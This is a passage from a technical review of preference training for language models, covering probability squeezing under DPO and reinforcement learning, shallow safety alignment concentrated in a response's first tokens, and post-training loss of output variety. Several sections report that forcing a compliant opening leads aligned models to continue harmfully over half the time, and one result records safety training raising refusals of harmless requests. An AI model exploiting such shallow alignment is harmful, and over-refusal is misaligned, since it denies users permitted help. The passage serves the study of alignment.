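| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
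| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO (mean probability) | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO (least likely tokens) | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gating clearly reduces squeezing, and with it preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But Cal-DPO achieves nearly as much without a gate. The evidence that gating improves answers is weak. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 68.7% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

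Gating also makes DPO less effective at suppressing rare bad outputs. Rejected responses fell by about 19 log units less than under plain DPO, leaving them roughly 200 million times more likely. The gate depends only on a response's probability, so it protects unlikely harmful responses as much as unlikely harmless ones. Penalties may also have benefits that measurements of squeezing don't capture. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that penalties helped shape out-of-distribution behaviour late in training, and suggests that they may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in generalisation.

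### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also penalises outputs, so the same softmax arithmetic applies, but it penalises rare outputs less often. A preference dataset can include output D from the worked example in every pass, while a policy that samples its own responses produces D once in a thousand draws. Penalising very unlikely whole responses should therefore cause little squeezing. But a long sampled response can contain several individually unlikely tokens, and if the response is wrong, training penalises all of them.

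Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that this squeezing limits what reasoning models learn. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 mathematics questions. Every 100 steps, they tested it on problems from a competition, with 128 attempts at each. The share of problems solved at least once did not rise steadily in any run. They propose alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own responses, favouring unlikely ones. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of problems within 128 attempts, ten percentage points more than with GRPO.

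These results are consistent with squeezing but don't establish it. Even without penalties, reward training would keep the same measure from improving, because it reinforces likely correct answers faster than unlikely ones. A stronger test would compare otherwise identical runs with and without negative updates and track the probabilities of outputs that neither run sampled. For now, the evidence for squeezing is much more direct in offline DPO than in reinforcement learning.

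### Training on the policy's own responses

DPO can also use on-policy pairs. In the iterative version that Lan and colleagues describe, developers divide the prompts into batches. For each batch, the current policy writes the responses, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the pairs before the next batch begins. This version needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, but it has two advantages.

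On-policy DPO penalises the policy's own responses, which are relatively likely, so it causes less squeezing. Ren offers this as the explanation for experiments in which on-policy DPO often outperformed offline DPO. Ren also tried to get part of the benefit without new samples, by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning so that they were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model was rated better than the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the same step reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated responses from 27.55 to 20.27 but did not reduce the fall for preferred responses, which was 12.20.

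Repeated sampling also partly makes up for missing coverage. In the example where only A and B were compared, a policy could move 90% of its probability to C without affecting the loss. If the next round draws pairs from that policy, most will contain C, and the reward model can give C a low score.

On-policy pairs can still shift probability toward harmful responses. The pairs that cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate to 33.4% came from the model's own responses. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labeled pairs from a varied set of other models, preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall. Two samples from a model that usually refuses tend to be similar refusals, and entanglement is worst when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues drew their pairs only once, before training, so a second round might have caught the new harmful responses.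 Choosing pairs whose responses differ clearly would address the cause more directly.

Like reinforcement learning, on-policy DPO will probably never sample the rarest harmful responses, so it can't train against them directly. A developer can add these responses to the data by hand as rejected examples, but unlikely rejected responses cause the most squeezing.

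## Which positions in a response change most

Many rare harmful responses are rare because their opening words are unlikely. A model that nearly always refuses a request seldom starts to comply, but once it has started, it will probably continue.

Suppose that, for some harmful request, the reference model starts to comply 10% of the time. After such an opening, it produces harmful content 95% of the time and reverts to a refusal 5% of the time. Training then cuts the rate of compliant openings to 0.01% without changing what the model does after them. The rate of harmful responses falls a thousandfold, from 9.5% to 0.0095%, but when the model does start to comply, it still produces harmful content 95% of the time.

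The optimum of the RLHF objective would change the continuation too, because it reweights rare responses as strongly as common ones. If the reward for turning back is one point higher than for carrying on, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy turns back 99.9% of the time after this opening, however rare the opening is. But a policy that learns from its own samples would produce this opening only once in 10,000 samples, so it gets little training on what should follow.

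The KL penalty isn't what keeps these continuations the same. Over a whole response, the penalty is a sum of per-token divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each term in the training objective is an average over text that the policy generates, so changing what follows an opening has almost no effect on the objective if the policy rarely produces that opening. Training on common responses might still change those continuations, because both depend on the same parameters. Researchers test this by comparing models token by token.

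### Most tokens barely change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used greedy decoding to generate aligned models' answers to 1,000 instructions. At each position, they checked how the base model ranked the chosen token given the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

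For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Shifted tokens made up less than 8% of tokens in all three pairs of models tested. They were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while factual words were mostly unshifted. The differences also shrank as the response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

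These figures are limited evidence about the effects of preference training. Two of the three aligned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison uses only token ranks, so a token can count as unshifted even if its probability rises from 30% to 99%. It also uses greedy decoding, which follows a single likely path, so it doesn't cover what happens after an unusual opening.

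Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes even fewer positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, using text that the trained versions wrote. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under the more restrictive SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats and finishes its answer. Individual responses also had isolated large changes throughout. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions.

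The few changed tokens had a large effect on accuracy. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text, its accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small fraction of the base model's choices into the trained model's text removed the gain.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematical text, where 5% of tokens accounted for half of the change in log-probability. The change at a token had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the model's uncertainty there. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because a token that starts at 99% can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability. The Qwen team found that DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions.

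### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked at text that aligned models almost never write. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

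These models usually refused with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Starting with a stock phrase makes a full refusal much more likely, because the model has already learned in pretraining how refusals continue. The table shows how often the base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses when the researchers fixed the opening words.

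| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Training that changed only the opening of a response could therefore make a model look safe on ordinary tests. The weakness would appear only if something else caused a response to begin by complying. When that happened, the aligned models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

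Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples any other opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write after a different opening.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the divergence in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, falls from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at later ones. Later tokens can still account for most of the total divergence because there are more of them. If the first five tokens averaged 1.8 and the next 95 averaged 0.5, the later tokens would contribute 47.5 of a total of 56.5.

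Much of this late divergence may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured most strongly relative to the aligned one, and these were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Like the Llama-2 and Gemma comparisons, their comparison combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

### How the number of plausible continuations shrinks

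Some of the decline along a response has nothing to do with alignment, because text becomes more predictable as it gets longer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses, and N is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. H can't be computed exactly, so it was estimated from 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, the estimate averages the entropy of each next-token distribution. For long ones, it averages the negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as responses get longer.

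Aligned Llama models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in one case. Over five tokens, that would reduce the number of plausible openings from about 249,000 to about 2.5.

The branching factor usually fell along the response in base models as well, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text written so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. Alignment lowered the branching factor overall and made its early fall steeper, but did not create the decline. When both models narrow toward the same predictable text, the divergence between them can shrink even if training pushed equally hard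 on early and late tokens.

The jump also suggests that an aligned model's narrowness depends partly on the preceding text being familiar. However, the measurements don't cover the tail of the distribution, because the researchers sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which discards up to a tenth of the probability at every step.

They suspected that alignment mainly steers the model towards stylistic words such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each response. Whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. The result fits the hypothesis, but the insertions replaced the base model's choices only where it was unsure, which may lower the branching factor whatever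 words are inserted. Inserting words without an assistant's style at the same points would separate the two effects.

Preference training accounts for only part of the narrowing. In one open series of checkpoints tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO (a standard RLHF algorithm) then lowered it to 2.17. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

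### Where the training signal is strongest

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment follows from the objective itself. Let h_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the policy might continue. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

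The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes token y_t more likely. If some next tokens lead to more harm than others, training uses the covariance to make the more harmful ones rarer. The covariance is zero when the expected harm is the same for every possible next token, and the position then contributes nothing to the gradient. Young calls the last position that can affect harm the harm horizon, and proves that no later position contributes to this gradient.

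A related quantity, harm information, is the average variance in expected harm that the choice of token at a given position creates. Its sum over all positions equals the total variance of harm. In the example at the start of this section, with harm scored as 0 or 1, the opening accounts for 94% of the variance under the reference model and the rest of the response for 6%. If the model switched to refusing 40% of the time after a compliant opening instead of 5%, the rest would account for 43%.

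The argument therefore depends on how firmly the opening determines the outcome. After a compliant start, Qi and colleagues' aligned models continued harmfully more than half the time but not always, so the opening can leave a good deal undecided. An exact horizon is even less realistic. A softmax model gives every continuation some probability, so the theorem requires that an answer that starts to comply and then stops receive the same harm score as one that carries on. A grader that reads the whole response would normally score them differently.

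Even when the outcome is undecided, the training signal at later positions can be weak because the formula averages over prefixes that the policy writes. When training cuts the probability of the compliant opening from 10% to 0.01%, it also cuts the signal from everything after that opening by a factor of a thousand. Developers can address this problem of rarely sampled outputs by training on text that includes such openings.

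Young concludes that shallow alignment is optimal for standard objectives and that better optimisation can't deepen it. This follows if the opening fully determines how harmful the response is. Otherwise the optimum also changes later behaviour, as in the example where the target turns back 99.9% of the time. A further theorem says that the optimum's divergence at each position tracks harm information. It assumes a small weight λ on harm, but λ is 1/β in the RLHF objective, so the usual β of 0.01 to 0.1 gives a λ of 10 to 100 when harm is scored from 0 to 1.

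The theorem also assumes that each position has its own parameters, though an appendix relaxes this. With shared parameters, training on earlier positions can also change later ones. Young proves that these changes have no correlation with harm and predicts that they won't make the model better at returning to a refusal. But the zero correlation follows from assuming that harm is already determined. It does not rule out that training a model to refuse at the start also makes later refusals more likely. The paper proposes a suitable test, which is to measure both the divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal at several positions.

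### Tokens that the model already predicts

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which applies to supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Both methods train on whole responses, so every token of a refusal contributes to the loss. The explanation is based on autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken.

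In preference fine-tuning, as in a policy-gradient step, the update to a token's logit shrinks as the token's probability rises. At a probability of 0.99, the update is a hundredth of its maximum size. If the base model gives each next token a probability close to 1 after the first few tokens of a refusal or a harmful answer, training would mostly change those first few tokens, which the base model doesn't predict well.

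To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They accept that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, since good text can usually be worded in several ways.

A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the maximum update, and a long response has many such tokens. The formal bound also applies only at the start of training. Consistency can explain why later tokens get somewhat weaker updates, but not why they would get almost none.

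The two theories make different predictions when a model decides what to do late in its response. If the signal's position depends on where the model decides, as in Young's analysis, the largest changes should also come late. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such models, which write an assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. After reinforcement learning, the divergence from the starting model was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded in the reply.

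When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply that followed was safe in every case, even before training. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that checked only the decision and whether a reply followed it raised the average safety score in multi-turn conversations from 66.3% to 90.4%. Refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4%.

### Training that reaches later tokens

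Developers can also change how a model continues after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later positions of harmful answers and often made the model more robust.

Young derives an objective with a similar purpose. It penalises the model for failing to produce refusal words after harmful prefixes. These prefixes come from a separate source, so the training signal doesn't depend on the model writing them. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusal words. For example, adding 5 raises the probability of producing one from 1% in the base model to 60%.

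DPO already does this in part. Its rejected responses can be whole harmful answers, so the loss covers harmful tokens that follow harmful openings, even if the policy would never sample them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that standard DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 3.3 on the paper's measure, averaged over three model families. The paper's method keeps the DPO loss but orders the pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model between three stages. It raised the suppression to 9.0 and lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar test prompts by 13.6 percentage points.

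These results count against the claim that standard objectives can't affect later tokens, but they don't show which part of the method caused the increase. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from where it started, which may account for some of it. The experiments also began with models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, so the results may not apply to ordinary training.

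In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the effect of training depends heavily on which text the reward covers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade both the reasoning and the answer, with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping reasoning and answer consistent, and being useful. The next table compares this method with two algorithms that use a single reward for a safe response. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in all three cases.

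| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| GRPO, single reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| PPO, single reward | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |

With a single reward, almost all of the answers became safe, but most of the reasoning did not. Sun and colleagues also report that the divergence between the model trained with their method and the starting model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce shallow alignment, which depends on the training data and rewards.

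High divergence at later tokens is better evidence that a model is safe when its behaviour also changes, since divergence alone could come from a change of format. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one did. The divergence rose to between 6 and 10 across the response, and harmful completions after a compliant start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), whose method also adjusts responses without retraining the model, reports a divergence of around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at later ones, with refusal words becoming more likely throughout.

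## How much variety is lost among likely outputs

In 2022, a widely read forum report described "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while an older model, davinci, spread its probability much more evenly. The report attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, so its behaviour was not evidence about RLHF.

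*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply written at the company Conjecture, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across several prompts no model consistently gave the most varied answers. The 2022 report had also described a story that kept ending with the narrator walking out, and davinci wrote the same ending at a temperature of 0.3. The reply had mistakenly treated davinci as the base of both newer models. Commenters pointed out that they descended from code-davinci-002, and the authors then added that model to the comparison.

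According to the reply, the KL penalty may preserve variety that ordinary fine-tuning loses. This protection is weak when β is small, and the reply notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report found lower entropy after RLHF. A few prompts that ask for a single number aren't enough to show whether the penalty preserves variety. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and argued that next-token entropy could miss this. A model that ends every story in a wedding may still have many likely choices for each word.

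### What the measures count

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, while four answers with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.24 bits. Entropy counts each wording as a separate output, so a model with 1,000 equally likely descriptions of a wedding has an entropy of about 10 bits, even though it only writes about weddings. Lexical measures, which count distinct words or word sequences across a set of responses, can also be high when every response is about the same subject.

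Embedding measures turn each response into a vector meant to represent its meaning, then compare responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. These measures would detect that all the stories are about weddings, but they can also score two quite different answers as similar because they share a subject.

Counting distinct answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. The Vendi score avoids a strict rule by computing an effective number of answers from their pairwise similarities. For two answers, the score is 2 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical, and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5.

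These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the base version of Olmo 3 7B with its reasoning version on story prompts. The reasoning version used more varied language, with the lexical score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with the average embedding distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

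Human judgements suggest that embeddings are only a rough guide, even to meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings of form, which depended most on whether both responses used lists.

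Embedding scores also need a sensible baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a 2025 claim that models from different developers give much the same answers. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.11, which made the similarity of responses to the same prompt look striking. But two responses to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.72 even when a clustering algorithm put them in different groups. Much of that similarity comes from a shared language, topic and chatty style, which any two people answering the same question might also share.

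Qiu and colleagues allow for this by comparing responses to the same prompt from one model with responses from different models. They sampled at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts, and scored them on 25 measures. The table shows four of these as distances, where 0 means identical.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
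| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 |

One model's answers to the same prompt are nearly the same when measured by embedding distance, but they share little wording. Their openings barely vary within a model, but differ between models nearly as much as openings paired at random.

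Qiu and colleagues also compared five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Distances between a model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures, falling on 17 of them. Distances between models changed on 21 measures, rising on 14. Newer models therefore repeat themselves more, but on most measures they have not become more like one another. Model sizes and architectures also changed over the period, so the trend can't be attributed to any one part of training.

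### Base and chat models compared

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in three experiments. In one, the models invented customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine. In another, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The third measured next-token entropy in 100 short biographies of a company founder.

| | Base | Chat |
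|---|---|---|
| Personality types among customers (of 16) | 16 | 6 |
| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |
| Average word similarity, Grace Hopper texts | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of the five likeliest next tokens | 1.48 bits | 0.96 bits |

The chat model's customers came from three countries and were all between 28 and 35 years old. Nearly all were women, whereas about 80% of the base model's customers were men, so the base model's greater variety did not make its customers representative. The entropy figures probably understate the gap between the models, because they include only five tokens, and the omitted tokens matter most when a distribution is spread out.

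The chat model's texts about Hopper fell into four clusters, which the paper calls attractor states. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. To disturb the text, the researcher took one of the chat model's usual openings, which gives Hopper's date and place of birth, and added "She was not". The next few tokens had low probabilities, as the model completed a sentence it would not have begun, and then the text returned to one of the familiar descriptions.

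That is a single example, and measuring how often a model recovers would require testing many different disturbances, with the base model as a control. Chat models also often fail to recover from some disturbances. When a response to a harmful request began with a compliant opening, the aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested continued with harmful content more than half the time. If attractors exist, they do not reliably pull a response back to the behaviour that training was meant to produce.

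### Filtering and longer answers

Some of the missing variety may not matter, because a base model's varied answers include many useless ones, as Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) point out in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. For example, Llama 2 once returned a fragment of computer data when asked which medicine to take for a cold. Lake and colleagues sampled five responses per question from the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models, using 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two responses have in common.

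| Questions | Model | Similarity | Average length (words) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| Disputed | Base with example answers | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| Disputed | Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended | Base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended | Base with example answers | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge how much of each base response the chat model's response already covered. Base responses with new information tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat model had written. On the disputed questions, most base responses argued for either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

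Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single response covers the range of reasonable views. A user may therefore see more views in a single answer than before, even though different users now see the same answer.

Length probably inflates the chat model's similarity score, because two long texts share more common words than two short ones. That would strengthen the case that little was lost. On the other hand, GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness, and it may give low ratings to answers that don't resemble an assistant's. The explanation also applies only where one reply can combine several answers, such as a list of four cold remedies. It doesn't cover choices like a story's plot or its hero's name, where a reply gives only one.

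Karouzos and colleagues tested the filtering explanation on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among correct responses only. If training just removed errors, the correct responses would be as varied as before. However, 83% of the loss of variety remained among correct responses on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each explains depends on the task.

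Losing variety among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers. On school mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model was already right 93% of the time, which left little to gain, but its answers were also so similar that extra samples added almost no information.

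### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Story writing shows narrowing that neither filtering nor longer answers can explain. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of four models: a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Some of these words are ordinary, such as "baker" and "mayor", but 51.2% of the stories contained a lighthouse and 26.5% a character called Elias. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

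Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and the words were also rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data. The model's later training data, which are also public, contain nearly 79,000 stories. The table shows how many of those stories include at least one of the 11 words.

| Training stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the words |
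|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words are more concentrated in the preference and reinforcement-learning data, but even there their share is far below 88%, so frequency alone cannot explain the result. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice.

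A small preference could be enough, since at β = 0.1 the DPO target turns a 55/45 split among labellers into 88/12. But DPO learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs would not directly train the model to favour them. Two simple next steps would be to count the words in the rejected stories and to send the same five requests to the checkpoints from before and after DPO.

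Many of the training stories also answer detailed requests, such as fan fiction about named characters, where the name Elias would rarely fit. The relevant comparison may be with the few stories whose requests left the plot and names to the writer. The 11 words could be much more common in those stories than in the training stories overall.

### How much of the loss comes from preference training

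Karouzos and colleagues separate the effects of the training stages using three lines of Olmo 3 checkpoints that start from the same base model:

- Think first learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models.
- Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and went straight to reinforcement learning.

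The table shows the change in average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the variety that Instruct lost overall (23 of 66 points), but only 4 of the 62 points that Think lost. Its effect seems to depend on how much variety remains after the supervised stage, although Think and Instruct also used different preference pairs. The branching-factor results for OLMo-2 were similarly mixed.

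Making Think answer without its written reasoning did not restore the variety, which suggests that the narrowing is in the learned distribution and not an effect of the format. RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks because the training had changed little, at least on school mathematics, where its variants solved between 50% and 61% of the problems, compared with 56% for the base model. These figures also come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely outputs, so they provide almost no information about rare ones.

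Preference training can also make different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through their training stages and found that the embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models' opening phrases and use of headings, however, grew further apart over the same stages.

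Some of the narrowness may already exist in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that supervised fine-tuning could reveal and amplify a tendency towards similar answers but did not introduce it, and that prompting alone could make base models lose variety much as instruction-tuned ones do. Lake and colleagues also found that showing the base model a few example answers produced about a third of the chat model's increase in similarity on disputed questions, and more than half on open-ended ones.

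Training could expose narrowness that the base model already had. Suppose a base model responds to a story request in the style of an AI assistant 1% of the time, and a quarter of those stories feature a character named Elias, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. Elias then appears in 0.26% of the base model's stories. If training only made the model always use the assistant style, this would rise to 25%, about a hundredfold increase, without any change in how the model writes within each style. Someone comparing the chat model with the base model's whole distribution would attribute the entire increase to training, but would find no change if they compared it with only the base model's assistant-style stories.

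*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers evidence that fine-tuning does more than expose what was already in the base model. Larger base models were no less varied than small ones, but larger fine-tuned models were less varied, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. The models that fitted the fine-tuning data best had the least varied outputs, as one would expect if the data were narrow. These results are still compatible with the Elias calculation, since larger models and longer training might also select the assistant style more completely.

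A base model doesn't perfectly reproduce the variety in its training data either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) used synthetic languages, whose true variety is known, and fitted 10,000 small GPT models to samples from each. Most of the models were less varied than the language they learned from, although those with the least data were more varied. Large models trained on natural text may behave differently, but some variety may be lost before fine-tuning begins.

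### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

If the KL penalty contributes to the loss, changing the penalty should restore some variety. Slocum and colleagues test this with Soft Preference Learning, the entropy-controlled version of DPO mentioned earlier. The method rests on the fact that the KL divergence is a difference of two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)\Big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

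The first term keeps the policy close to the reference and the second rewards variety, but standard RLHF and DPO give both the weight β. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, α, which leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

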